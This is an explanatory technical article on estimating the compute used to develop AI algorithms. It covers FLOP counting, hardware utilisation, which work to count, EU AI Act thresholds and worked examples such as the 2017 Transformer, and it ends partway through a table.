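# Estimating the Compute Used to Develop AI Algorithms: Total Operations, Hardware Throughput and Uncertainty

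## What development compute is and why people estimate it

Development compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while people create a new AI method. It covers the experiments in the published paper as well as trial runs, failures and abandoned versions that the paper omits. Research groups seldom publish the total, so anyone who wants it has to estimate it, usually from a paper, a few facts about chips and an assumption about what the paper leaves out.

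An algorithmic innovation is a change in how people build or train AI models that gets better results from the same computing power, or the same results from less. The best-known example is the Transformer, from which nearly all current language models descend. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Most earlier translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. The Transformer uses a calculation called attention to relate all the words to one another at once, so a chip can process the whole sentence in parallel.

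Other innovations, such as FlashAttention, change how the chip carries out a calculation without changing the mathematics. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) argued in *FlashAttention* that attention was slow mainly because chips kept moving numbers to and from memory. They split the calculation into blocks that fit in a chip's small, fast memory, and recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them. Their benchmark shows that the number of operations is a poor guide to how long a job takes. The new version needed 75.2 billion operations, compared with 66.6 billion for the standard one, but finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

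Developing either kind of method requires running models, mostly to train them. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters; the biggest Transformer of 2017 had 213 million. During training, the network makes a prediction from an example (the forward pass). Software then compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the network to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Inference, the use of a model after training, needs only forward passes, so it takes about a third as much arithmetic as training for the same amount of text.

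### Units and a small calculation

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Writers also use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", sometimes for the count and sometimes for the rate, so the meaning depends on context. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts that pair as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do in their specifications. Some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total.

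AI developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform many operations at once. A GPU-hour is one such chip used for one hour, so four chips running for five hours make 20 GPU-hours. The unit is convenient because developers often log it, but a GPU-hour in 2026 involves far more arithmetic than one in 2016. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, an estimator also needs the chip's peak throughput and its utilisation. Peak throughput is the chip's maximum specified rate, which depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, but only about 67 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real job achieves.

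The four quantities fit together like this:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

One H100 running for one hour at 35% utilisation performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (1 GPU × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.35).

Utilisation is low because chips are often idle until data arrives from memory or results arrive from other chips, and because few workloads divide evenly enough to keep every part of a chip busy. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), an online guide to compute accounting, distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the arithmetic that the model's design requires, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts every operation that the chip executes. The extra operations in FlashAttention's recomputation therefore count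 only towards hardware FLOP utilisation. Estimates of development compute normally use model FLOP utilisation.

### Total operations and hardware capacity

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two measures of the compute used to develop an algorithm. Total operations is the FLOP count summed over the experiments. Hardware capacity is the combined peak throughput of the chips the researchers used, in TFLOP/s. Here are Barnett's figures for three innovations, with the operations also converted into hours on a single H100 at 35% utilisation.

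| Innovation | Total operations (FLOP) | H100-hours | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 32 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 500 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | negligible | – | 50,000 |

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the throughput of a single H100. They reached 4 × 10¹⁹ operations by running the machine for days. ZeRO is a technique for splitting a model's training state across many chips. Testing it, by contrast, requires many chips at once but not a full training run. A few forward and backward passes are enough to check speed and memory use, and the computation is mathematically equivalent to training without ZeRO.

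These tests use negligible compute compared with training a large model, which is the comparison that matters for most purposes, but not compared with the total reported for the Transformer. Ten minutes on 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware at 35% utilisation comes to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a quarter of Barnett's figure for the Transformer. Barnett lists another technique of this family, PTD-P, at 479,232 TFLOP/s, the capacity of some 1,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Ten minutes on that hardware at the same utilisation would come to 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the Transformer's reported total.

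### Compute used, compute required and the final run

Even when the unit is clear, an innovation's compute can mean three different totals. The narrowest is the compute of the final training run, which produced the released model. Vaswani and colleagues estimated this at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for their largest model. Compute used is all the computation the developers actually performed. Compute required is the least that would have been enough to make the same discovery.

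Barnett's 4.0 × 10¹⁹ for the Transformer estimates another quantity, the compute used for the experiments that the paper reports. These include ablations, runs in which the researchers removed or changed one component to see how much it mattered. The estimate may be too low even for those experiments, because the paper describes two models of the largest size, one for German and one for French, and by the paper's own arithmetic those two alone come to 4.6 × 10¹⁹. The true total for developing the Transformer was higher. The paper's note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", but the published table of variations has about twenty rows.

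So the reported experiments give a lower bound on the compute used but not, as Barnett points out, on the compute required, because researchers with less compute could have trained smaller models, stopped poor runs earlier or skipped some comparisons. Nobody can observe the compute required directly, since it is a counterfactual. Estimators can only argue about how much of the compute used was avoidable.

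### Who needs the estimates

One use of development compute estimates is in regulating AI. Some proposals would impose a compute cap, which limits the FLOP an actor may use or the hardware capacity it may hold. Better algorithms make a cap less effective, and Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. That depends on how much compute it takes to develop innovations, which Barnett investigated by cataloguing 36 of them.

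Whether developers could have made an innovation under a cap depends partly on whether the cap limits operations or hardware. Barnett's example of a FLOP cap is 10²¹ per month, slightly more than one H100 can do in a month at 35% utilisation. His example of a hardware cap is 5,000 TFLOP/s, or five H100s, which could do about four and a half times as much in the same month. The difference between the compute developers used and the compute they needed matters more. An estimator who counts only published experiments will judge some innovations possible under a cap that would have stopped their developers partway, while one who counts every run will judge some impossible that developers could have achieved within the cap by using less compute. Barnett expects the comparison, on balance, to overstate the effect of caps. That is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about how much compute developers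 could have saved, and leaving out unreported experiments biases the comparison towards understating the effect.

Forecasters also need these estimates to judge how much automation could speed up AI research. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask whether automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this, since even a million automated researchers would have to test their ideas on the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The answer depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models or whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at full scale.

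*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 data points on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of experiments, but if it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. When compute is measured in raw operations, the estimate is 2.58, which supports a runaway acceleration. When it is measured in the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero and supports a hard bottleneck.

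The roughest estimate in that analysis is research compute. The companies did not publish it, so Whitfill and Wu took one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but steady, the error changes only the constant term of the regression and does not affect the results. If the ratio drifted over the decade, both results could be wrong. The second is more sensitive to drift, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Better estimates of development compute would help show whether the ratio drifted, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending.

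A third group wants to know how much it costs to catch up. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that if a leader spends most of its money finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The Transformer is an extreme case, since the 32 H100-hours in the table above would cost less than $100 at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that they assume. Competitors learn from publications, rumours and departing staff, and they can train on text generated by the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's earlier o1.

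Yet followers still run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public, spent several times as much on other research computing as on their final runs. Evidently, a follower still has to get a known method to work on its own models and data. A follower will therefore usually need more compute than the leader's final run but less than the leader's full development compute, so estimating both gives a rough range for its budget.

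### From the visible experiments to the total

Development compute is hard to estimate mainly because the reported experiments are only a fraction of the total. Many machine-learning papers now include a checklist with a question about whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), a paper on language models that read raw bytes, answers "substantially more" but gives no figure.

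Where researchers have disclosed their total compute, it is much larger than the compute of their reported experiments. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) lists about 251 GPU-hours for its final runs of language models and about 1,155 when reruns, failures and debugging are included. The total-to-reported ratio (development compute divided by the compute of all reported experiments) is therefore 4.6 for this part of the project.

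The total-to-final ratio divides by the final run alone, so it is usually larger. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts it above 5 for the Olmo 3 language models, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) puts it above 25 for the speech model Moshi. Multiplying the compute for a paper's full set of experiments by this ratio would count the ablations and baselines twice.

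An estimate of development compute usually proceeds in this order:

1. Decide which work belongs to the innovation. FlashAttention builds on the Transformer, for instance, and the estimator has to say whether any of the earlier work counts.
2. Estimate the operations in a single training run, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from chips, hours and utilisation.
3. Do the same for every experiment that the paper reports, and add them up.
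4. Work out the hardware capacity from the number and type of chips. This is a separate result and needs no FLOP count.
5. Multiply the reported operations by a total-to-reported ratio, taken from projects with public logs that resemble the one in question.
6. Check the answer from the other direction where a company's spending or chip count is known, and add any text generation or AI research agents that the earlier steps missed.
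7. Give a range, commonly a 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and find out which assumption does most to widen it.

For the Transformer, steps 1 to 3 give roughly Barnett's figure of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the total-to-reported ratio were between 2 and 10, a range chosen only for illustration, development compute would be between 8 × 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

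## Deciding which work counts towards an innovation

That range for the Transformer covers only the work for a single paper. It leaves out the earlier research on attention that the team built on, and the later experiments in which other groups made the design work in far larger models. An estimator could reasonably include either, and has to decide before calculating the total.

Which work to count depends on the question. To judge whether a team could have made its discovery under a compute cap, an estimator needs to count all the operations behind that discovery, including runs that also helped another project. When estimating the total for a whole field's research, the main danger is counting the same run twice.

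### The introducing paper and later validation

Two innovations appear twice in Barnett's catalogue, once for the paper that introduced them and once for later work at the Chinese company DeepSeek. One is fill-in-the-middle. Language models normally learn to continue a text from left to right, so they cannot use what comes after a gap. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut training documents into three pieces and moved the middle piece to the end, so the model learned to write it after seeing both sides. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the change, on code and on ordinary language, for a total of 32 main runs. Each run used 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). They also ran ablations, for instance on how many documents to rearrange. Barnett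 estimates the total compute at 6.55 × 10²² FLOP.

His entry for DeepSeek's validation is 8.64 × 10²² FLOP. The figure matches a model that Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, describe. The smaller of their two coding models uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token, and they trained it on 6 trillion new tokens. Each parameter in use takes about six FLOP per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

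6 × 2.4 × 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹² = 8.64 × 10²² FLOP

The run described as validation of fill-in-the-middle was the main training run of a released product. DeepSeek would presumably have trained a small coding model anyway, and rearranging documents adds almost no arithmetic, so validating the method took almost no extra compute. The run was also a weak test, because DeepSeek switched the method off for its larger model. The two models therefore differ in both size and method, and comparing them cannot isolate the method's effect.

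The other pair concerns multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. Barnett gives 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP for the original paper and 1.74 × 10²³ for DeepSeek's work on its V3 model. The DeepSeek figure cannot include training the released model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The entry must therefore cover smaller test runs. Barnett counted a production run in one case and left it out in the other. The table shows how each choice changes the totals.

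| What the estimator counts | Fill-in-the-middle (FLOP) | Multi-token prediction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing paper only | 6.55 × 10²² | 3.85 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's entry only | 8.64 × 10²² | 1.74 × 10²³ |
| Both entries merged | 1.52 × 10²³ | 5.59 × 10²³ |
| Introducing paper, DeepSeek's tests and its whole released model | 2.1 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

Merging multiplies the original figure by 2.3 for fill-in-the-middle and by 1.45 for multi-token prediction. Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP per innovation, the two fill-in-the-middle entries would each be within the limit, but the merged entry would exceed it. Both multi-token entries already exceed it. The mergers barely change the share of catalogue entries below 10²³ FLOP, which goes from 29 of 36 (81%) to 27 of 34 (79%). A merged entry also needs a single date, and for fill-in-the-middle the estimator would have to choose between July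 2022 and June 2024.

There is a case for including validation. As Barnett acknowledges, showing that a method works at scale can take much more compute than inventing it, and a company may not risk an expensive run on a method that nobody has tried at a similar size. But validation has no clear end point. Each new adopter tests the method again, so the compute counted towards a popular innovation would keep growing every year after its invention. Later work may also change the method. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction predicts the extra tokens one after another, whereas the original predicts them in parallel. This difference is a reason to keep those entries separate, even for someone who would merge the other pair.

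A reasonable default is to base the estimate only on the paper that introduced the innovation and to list validation compute separately. Validation should include only runs, or extra operations within runs, that the developers would not otherwise have carried out. Very little compute would count as validation for fill-in-the-middle at DeepSeek.

### Prior work and reused models

Every innovation builds on earlier work. For fill-in-the-middle, Bavarian and colleagues used only Transformer models, and they cite three earlier groups that rearranged documents in a similar way. Barnett does not count this earlier work and lists the omission as a limitation. Adding the Transformer's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would raise the fill-in-the-middle figure by less than a thousandth, because early experiments were so much smaller.

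Recent ancestors add more compute than older ones, because Barnett finds that the compute behind a typical innovation grows about 2.5-fold a year. If each innovation grew out of exactly one other, made a year earlier, the whole line of ancestors would add about 65% to the latest one's compute (1/2.53 + 1/2.53² + …). With two parents each, the total would be nearly five times the latest innovation's own compute, and with three the sum would have no limit. The sum grows so large because it treats every ancestor as a separate paper, when in fact many branches lead back to the same few. Including lineage in a total therefore requires a list of distinct papers, each counted once. For a single innovation, it is simpler to leave lineage out and name the closest predecessors.

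Reused models raise the same problem more acutely, because the developers could not have run their experiment without them. DeepSeek started training its small coding model from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, that had already learned from 4.2 trillion tokens. At the same six FLOP per parameter per token, training the checkpoint took another 6.0 × 10²² FLOP, which brings the model's total to 1.47 × 10²³ FLOP.

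When Epoch AI records a model's training compute, it includes the compute used to pretrain any base model it was built on. That suits a database of models, where the aim is to measure all the compute that went into the finished model. It suits innovations less well, because a team that downloads a model and tests an idea on it uses only the compute needed for the test, and another team under a compute cap could download the same model. If the cap would have stopped anyone from training the base model, an estimator should also give the base model's compute as a second figure.

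### Baselines, evaluation and generated data

Baselines, models trained in the ordinary way for comparison, count towards an innovation if the developers ran them for the project. Results copied from an earlier paper add nothing because they required no new compute. Half of the 32 main fill-in-the-middle runs are baselines. Bavarian and colleagues' central claim is that models learn to fill gaps without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction, and nobody could establish that without the ordinary models. Including baselines affects the estimate considerably, because the four largest runs together used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of Barnett's total, and two of those four are baselines.

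Evaluation usually takes too little compute to matter. Bavarian and colleagues tested their finished models on 8,488 gap-filling tasks, with at least 100 to 200 samples for each. At 200 samples per task, and assuming a generous 500 tokens per sample, testing the largest model would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.3% of the 4.1 × 10²¹ needed to train it. But evaluation can take most of the compute for a method that changes how a finished model answers, because it may be the whole experiment.

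Generating training data can account for most of a project's compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the work. An estimate should therefore include the compute developers use to generate data for a project, even if they throw some of that data away. The compute used to produce data they download should be left out, for the same reason as the compute used to train a downloaded model.

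### Experiments that serve several innovations

Researchers often test more than one idea in the same run. DeepSeek's small coding model combined fill-in-the-middle with a new collection of code, so a catalogue that also listed the collection as an innovation could include the same 8.64 × 10²² FLOP under both. Zhu and colleagues also tested the collection separately by training models with a billion parameters on the old and new data, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Where such a dedicated test exists, its compute is the better figure for the innovation, because the developers ran it only to test that innovation.

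Where no dedicated test exists, the estimator has three options:

- Charge the whole run to each innovation. This suits questions about caps, since a team developing only one of the ideas would still have needed a run.
- Divide the run among the innovations. The shares then add up correctly, but nothing in the experiment determines what they should be, and an equal split makes each idea look cheaper the more ideas the developers tested together.
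- Charge each innovation only for the operations it added. This works for production runs that would have gone ahead anyway, but it would leave a purpose-built experiment largely unassigned.

Counting a shared run's compute in full is the safest choice for a single innovation, provided that the estimator labels the run as shared and includes it only once in any sum. Erben and colleagues recommend much the same for models made by merging several others. They would count a shared base model once and then add the compute specific to each branch.

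### Innovations with negligible FLOP

Barnett marks 13 of his 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replace. Like ZeRO, these need only a short test, not a full training run. However, the new version may add numbers in a different order, so rounding can cause tiny differences, and a cautious team might still train a model to check that these differences do no harm.

Only eight of the 13 equivalent implementations have "negligible" in the FLOP column. The catalogue's ninth negligible entry is SentencePiece, a tool for dividing text into tokens, which is not an equivalent implementation. The other five range from 1.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a memory-saving form of attention to 6.98 × 10²² FLOP for tensor parallelism. The largest figure is about 36,000 times the smallest, although researchers could have checked all these methods in a similar way.

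Tensor parallelism divides the large tables of numbers inside each layer of a network among several chips, so that they can jointly run a model too big for one. Its compute figure is high because its developers went on to train large language models with it. Using that much compute would take 36 days at the 64,000 TFLOP/s that Barnett lists for their hardware and 35% utilisation. Ten minutes on the same machines would use 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one five-thousandth as much, and might have been enough to check the outputs and the speed. The catalogue entry counts the compute the researchers chose to use. They had good reason to do a full training run, since it is persuasive evidence that a system keeps working for weeks, but a team with little compute could have skipped it and still had the method.

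For these innovations, an estimator should give two figures, one for the developers' runs and one for a short test. A rough number is more useful than "negligible", which cannot be added or averaged.

### How the European Union draws the line

Regulators face the same problem when they attach legal duties to an amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses systemic risk. A lower figure of 10²³ helps to identify general-purpose models in the first place. The European Commission (2025) explained in its July guidelines what companies should count:

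| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Exploratory research and failed experiments with generated data |
| Generating private training data, including samples later discarded | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of earlier weights that the model incorporates or starts from | Training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
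| | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Evaluation and safety testing |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

This boundary is nearly the reverse of the one for development compute. The Commission wants to predict what a model can do, so it excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which describes most research on algorithms. A company releasing the largest fill-in-the-middle model would count about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for that model's run and nothing for the other 31. Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that discarded experiments contribute more to the field as a whole than to any one model. This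 argument is sound for a law about models, but it makes figures reported under the Act of little use for estimating the compute behind an innovation.

Counting the compute used to train reused weights can put a model over a threshold. DeepSeek's small coding model took 1.47 × 10²³ FLOP if the training of its starting checkpoint is included, but less than the 10²³ threshold if only the last 6 trillion tokens are counted. The Commission also counts more of the compute used to generate data than its outside advisers proposed. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out any data that other developers could reuse, partly because auditors would struggle to trace it.

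The Commission lets companies use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and expects them to document their assumptions. This is reasonable for a company with its own logs and a fixed list of what to count. But when an outsider estimates development compute, the choice of which work to count can by itself change the total by a factor of three for fill-in-the-middle and ten for multi-token prediction.

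### A scope statement

An estimator who starts from a paper could copy the following statement and change whatever the question requires:

We estimate the FLOP that developers used to create an innovation, up to the publication of the paper that introduced it. We count all training runs for that paper, including baselines and ablations, as well as evaluation and data generation, even if the developers discarded the data. We exclude earlier research and existing models and data, but we name any that the work depended on. We list later validation separately and count only compute that the developers would not otherwise have used. If a run tested several innovations, we count it in full towards each, but only once in any total across innovations. If the method leaves the mathematics unchanged, we also give the compute of a short test. We account for unreported experiments with a separate, stated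 correction.

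## Estimating the operations in one training run

Each training run within scope needs its own estimate in FLOP. One method is to multiply the number of operations the model needs for each token by the number of tokens. The other is to start from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a paper gives enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. Using both is better, since the two methods tend to go wrong for different reasons.

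### Counting operations

Each connection between an input and an output of a layer takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096 has about 4.2 million parameters and takes about 8.4 million FLOP per token. Nearly every parameter in a standard Transformer is used once per token, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

In the backward pass, the software calculates two things for each layer: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation is a multiplication of the same size as the forward one. That makes 4 FLOP backward and 6 in all:

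training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. If a paper omits D, the estimator can multiply the tokens in each batch by the number of training steps. Adjusting the parameters adds few operations because it happens only once per batch.

The formula became standard after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used it to compare models of very different sizes. In tests for Epoch AI, Hobbhahn found the 2:1 ratio of backward to forward arithmetic in the layers that account for most of the computation. Some minor operations had a ratio of 1:1, but they hardly affect the total. For image networks that apply the same parameters at many positions, the formula should use the number of connections instead of the number of parameters.

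### Corrections to the formula

**Attention.** The formula covers only multiplication by parameters. Attention also compares tokens with one another and averages the results, which takes arithmetic but no parameters. The developers of PaLM, a Google language model, added a term for this, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives as:

FLOP per token = 6N + 12 × L × d × T

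L is the number of layers, d the combined width of the attention heads and T the sequence length in tokens. The factor of 12 comes from assuming that the model compares every token with every other. A model that processes text from left to right compares each token only with earlier ones, on average half the sequence, so the necessary arithmetic is 6 × L × d × T. Developers use both conventions.

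In a standard Transformer, attention adds a fraction T/(12d) to the basic operation count, where T is the sequence length in tokens and d is the model's width. At d = T/12, attention therefore takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined, and the width has to be many times T/12 before an estimator can ignore attention. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because they considered it small whenever d exceeds T/12. With the 1,024-token sequences they mostly used, attention adds 5% for a model with a width of 1,600.

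The correction for attention matters most for small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which describes training software written by AI, puts attention at 26.5% of all FLOP for a model with 130 million parameters and 18.8% for one with half a billion, both on 4,096-token sequences. But according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention took only about 2% of the FLOP for a recent language model because each token could attend only to others in the same document. Estimating attention's share therefore requires knowing both the sequence length and how the developers packed documents together.

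**Embeddings.** A language model starts by looking up each token in an embedding table, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the end, it multiplies by a table of the same size to score every possible next token. The parameter count N should therefore include the output table but not the input table. If the model uses one table for both, N should include it once.

Published parameter counts differ in whether they include embeddings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded them, while the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model included them. The choice barely matters for large models, but it can matter a lot for the small ones used in many ablations. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compares the counts for 16 models. Leaving out the output table lowers N by 8% for a model with 902 million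 parameters. For one with 5 million, it lowers N by 93.5%, making the estimate about 15 times too low. Wrongly including a separate input table would nearly double the count for the smallest model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the treatment of embeddings as one of the main reasons Kaplan and colleagues' scaling results differ from later ones.

**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. N should include only the active parameters, those that a given token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so using the larger number for N would make the estimate 18 times too high.

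Researchers often freeze part of a model and train the rest. The software doesn't compute gradients for the frozen parameters, so each takes 4 FLOP per token instead of 6. If no trainable layer comes before them, the backward pass can skip them, and each takes only 2. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), a study of how models work internally, counts only a forward pass for the frozen model under study, but both forward and backward passes for the networks that the researchers trained.

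**Recomputed activations.** Storing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard them and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8 and increases the arithmetic by 33%. Most projects recompute less. For attention, for example, *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) counts the backward pass as 2.5 times the forward arithmetic instead of 2.

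Estimates of development compute normally leave out recomputation. The exception is an estimate for a compute cap that relies on counters inside the chips, an option Barnett mentions, because those counters would include every operation.

New designs may require further corrections. The billion-parameter model in *ForgeTrain* has an additional layer and output table for predicting extra tokens, and these account for 18.3% of its FLOP. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) warns that as model designs change, hand-written formulas can become wrong without anyone noticing. For an unfamiliar design, the hardware method may be more reliable.

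### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak throughput per chip and the utilisation. Epoch AI's example is Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI reported using about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, which have a peak of 125 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Papers often report the chip and the time, and the peak for the relevant number format is on the chip's specification sheet, but the utilisation is usually missing.

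*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines model FLOP utilisation as tokens per second, multiplied by the FLOP needed per token and divided by peak throughput. Calculating it requires a count of the model's operations, so any mistake in that count carries over to the result. The "GPU utilisation" figure that monitoring software displays does not belong in the formula, because it can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory and does little arithmetic.

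The table gives values from Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and the Beam developers. It also gives values from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), in which DeepSeek's engineers published measurements of their own system.

| Training | Utilisation | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model | 25% | Published figure cited by Epoch AI |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% | Published figure cited by Epoch AI |
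| Typical large run | 30–50% | Epoch AI's working range |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | Measurement by Zhao and colleagues |
| Beam, main training stage | 18–21% | Measurement by its developers |
| Image networks on a single P100 chip | 30–75% | Hobbhahn's tests |
| Runs that nobody has tried hard to optimise | 10% | Subjective estimate cited by Epoch AI |

The 30–50% range describes teams with a much stronger financial reason to make their code fast than researchers running a short ablation have. Epoch AI's researchers asked a few PhD students, most of whom had not tried to optimise their runs, and the typical answer was "I press the train button and wait". This is thin evidence, and so is the 10% figure. Small experiments also have an advantage, because a model that fits on a single chip loses no time waiting for other chips. For an ordinary experiment with no reported utilisation, a range of 10–40%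 with a central value of 20% seems reasonable.

Even large recent runs can fall below Epoch AI's range. The Beam developers reached 21% on Nvidia's B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, more than twice that of an H100. Memory has not sped up as much as arithmetic, so faster chips are harder to keep busy. The developers' average dropped to 18% when they included the slow period after each restart. The lower figure is the better choice for estimates whose GPU-hours include restarts.

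A profiler, a tool that records what a program does as it runs, can measure the operations directly, but its counts can be unreliable. Hobbhahn tested profilers on 13 image networks. Several counted the forward pass correctly but could not handle the backward pass. Nvidia's Nsight Systems covered both, but missed some operations and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. Its count per image also changed with the number of images in a batch, which should have made no difference.

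Hobbhahn could remove the duplicates but not restore the missing operations. Two networks still appeared to have utilisation of around 4%, probably because of counting errors. The 30–75% range for the others assumes that the software had switched to 16-bit numbers. Without that assumption, all the values would double, and the highest would be an impossible 150%. Profilers may have improved since, but it is safer to use one only for the forward pass and multiply the result by three.

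### The large Transformer of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues gave both the hardware and the design of their largest model, so an estimator can try both methods on it. They trained it on eight P100 chips for 3.5 days and assumed 9.5 TFLOP/s per chip:

8 × 3.5 × 86,400 × 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

They described 9.5 TFLOP/s as the chip's sustained rate. But Barnett's capacity figure of 85 TFLOP/s for the same machine implies a peak of about 10.6 TFLOP/s per chip, so they in effect assumed 90% utilisation. Epoch AI considers anything over 75% very unlikely even on a single chip. The published figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

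Epoch AI's own operation count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸, less than a third as much. Most of the difference is due to utilisation, but the count also contains a mistake. Each attention layer in this model has 16 heads, and each head turns the model's full 1,024 numbers per token into sets of 64. Epoch AI's calculation uses 64 for the input width as well. It also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 for German. Correcting both gives these figures for the forward pass:

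| Part of the model | Epoch AI's count (million FLOP per token) | Corrected count (million FLOP per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention layers | 46 | 152 |
| 12 feed-forward layers | 201 | 201 |
| Output layer | 61 | 76 |
| Total | 309 | 430 |

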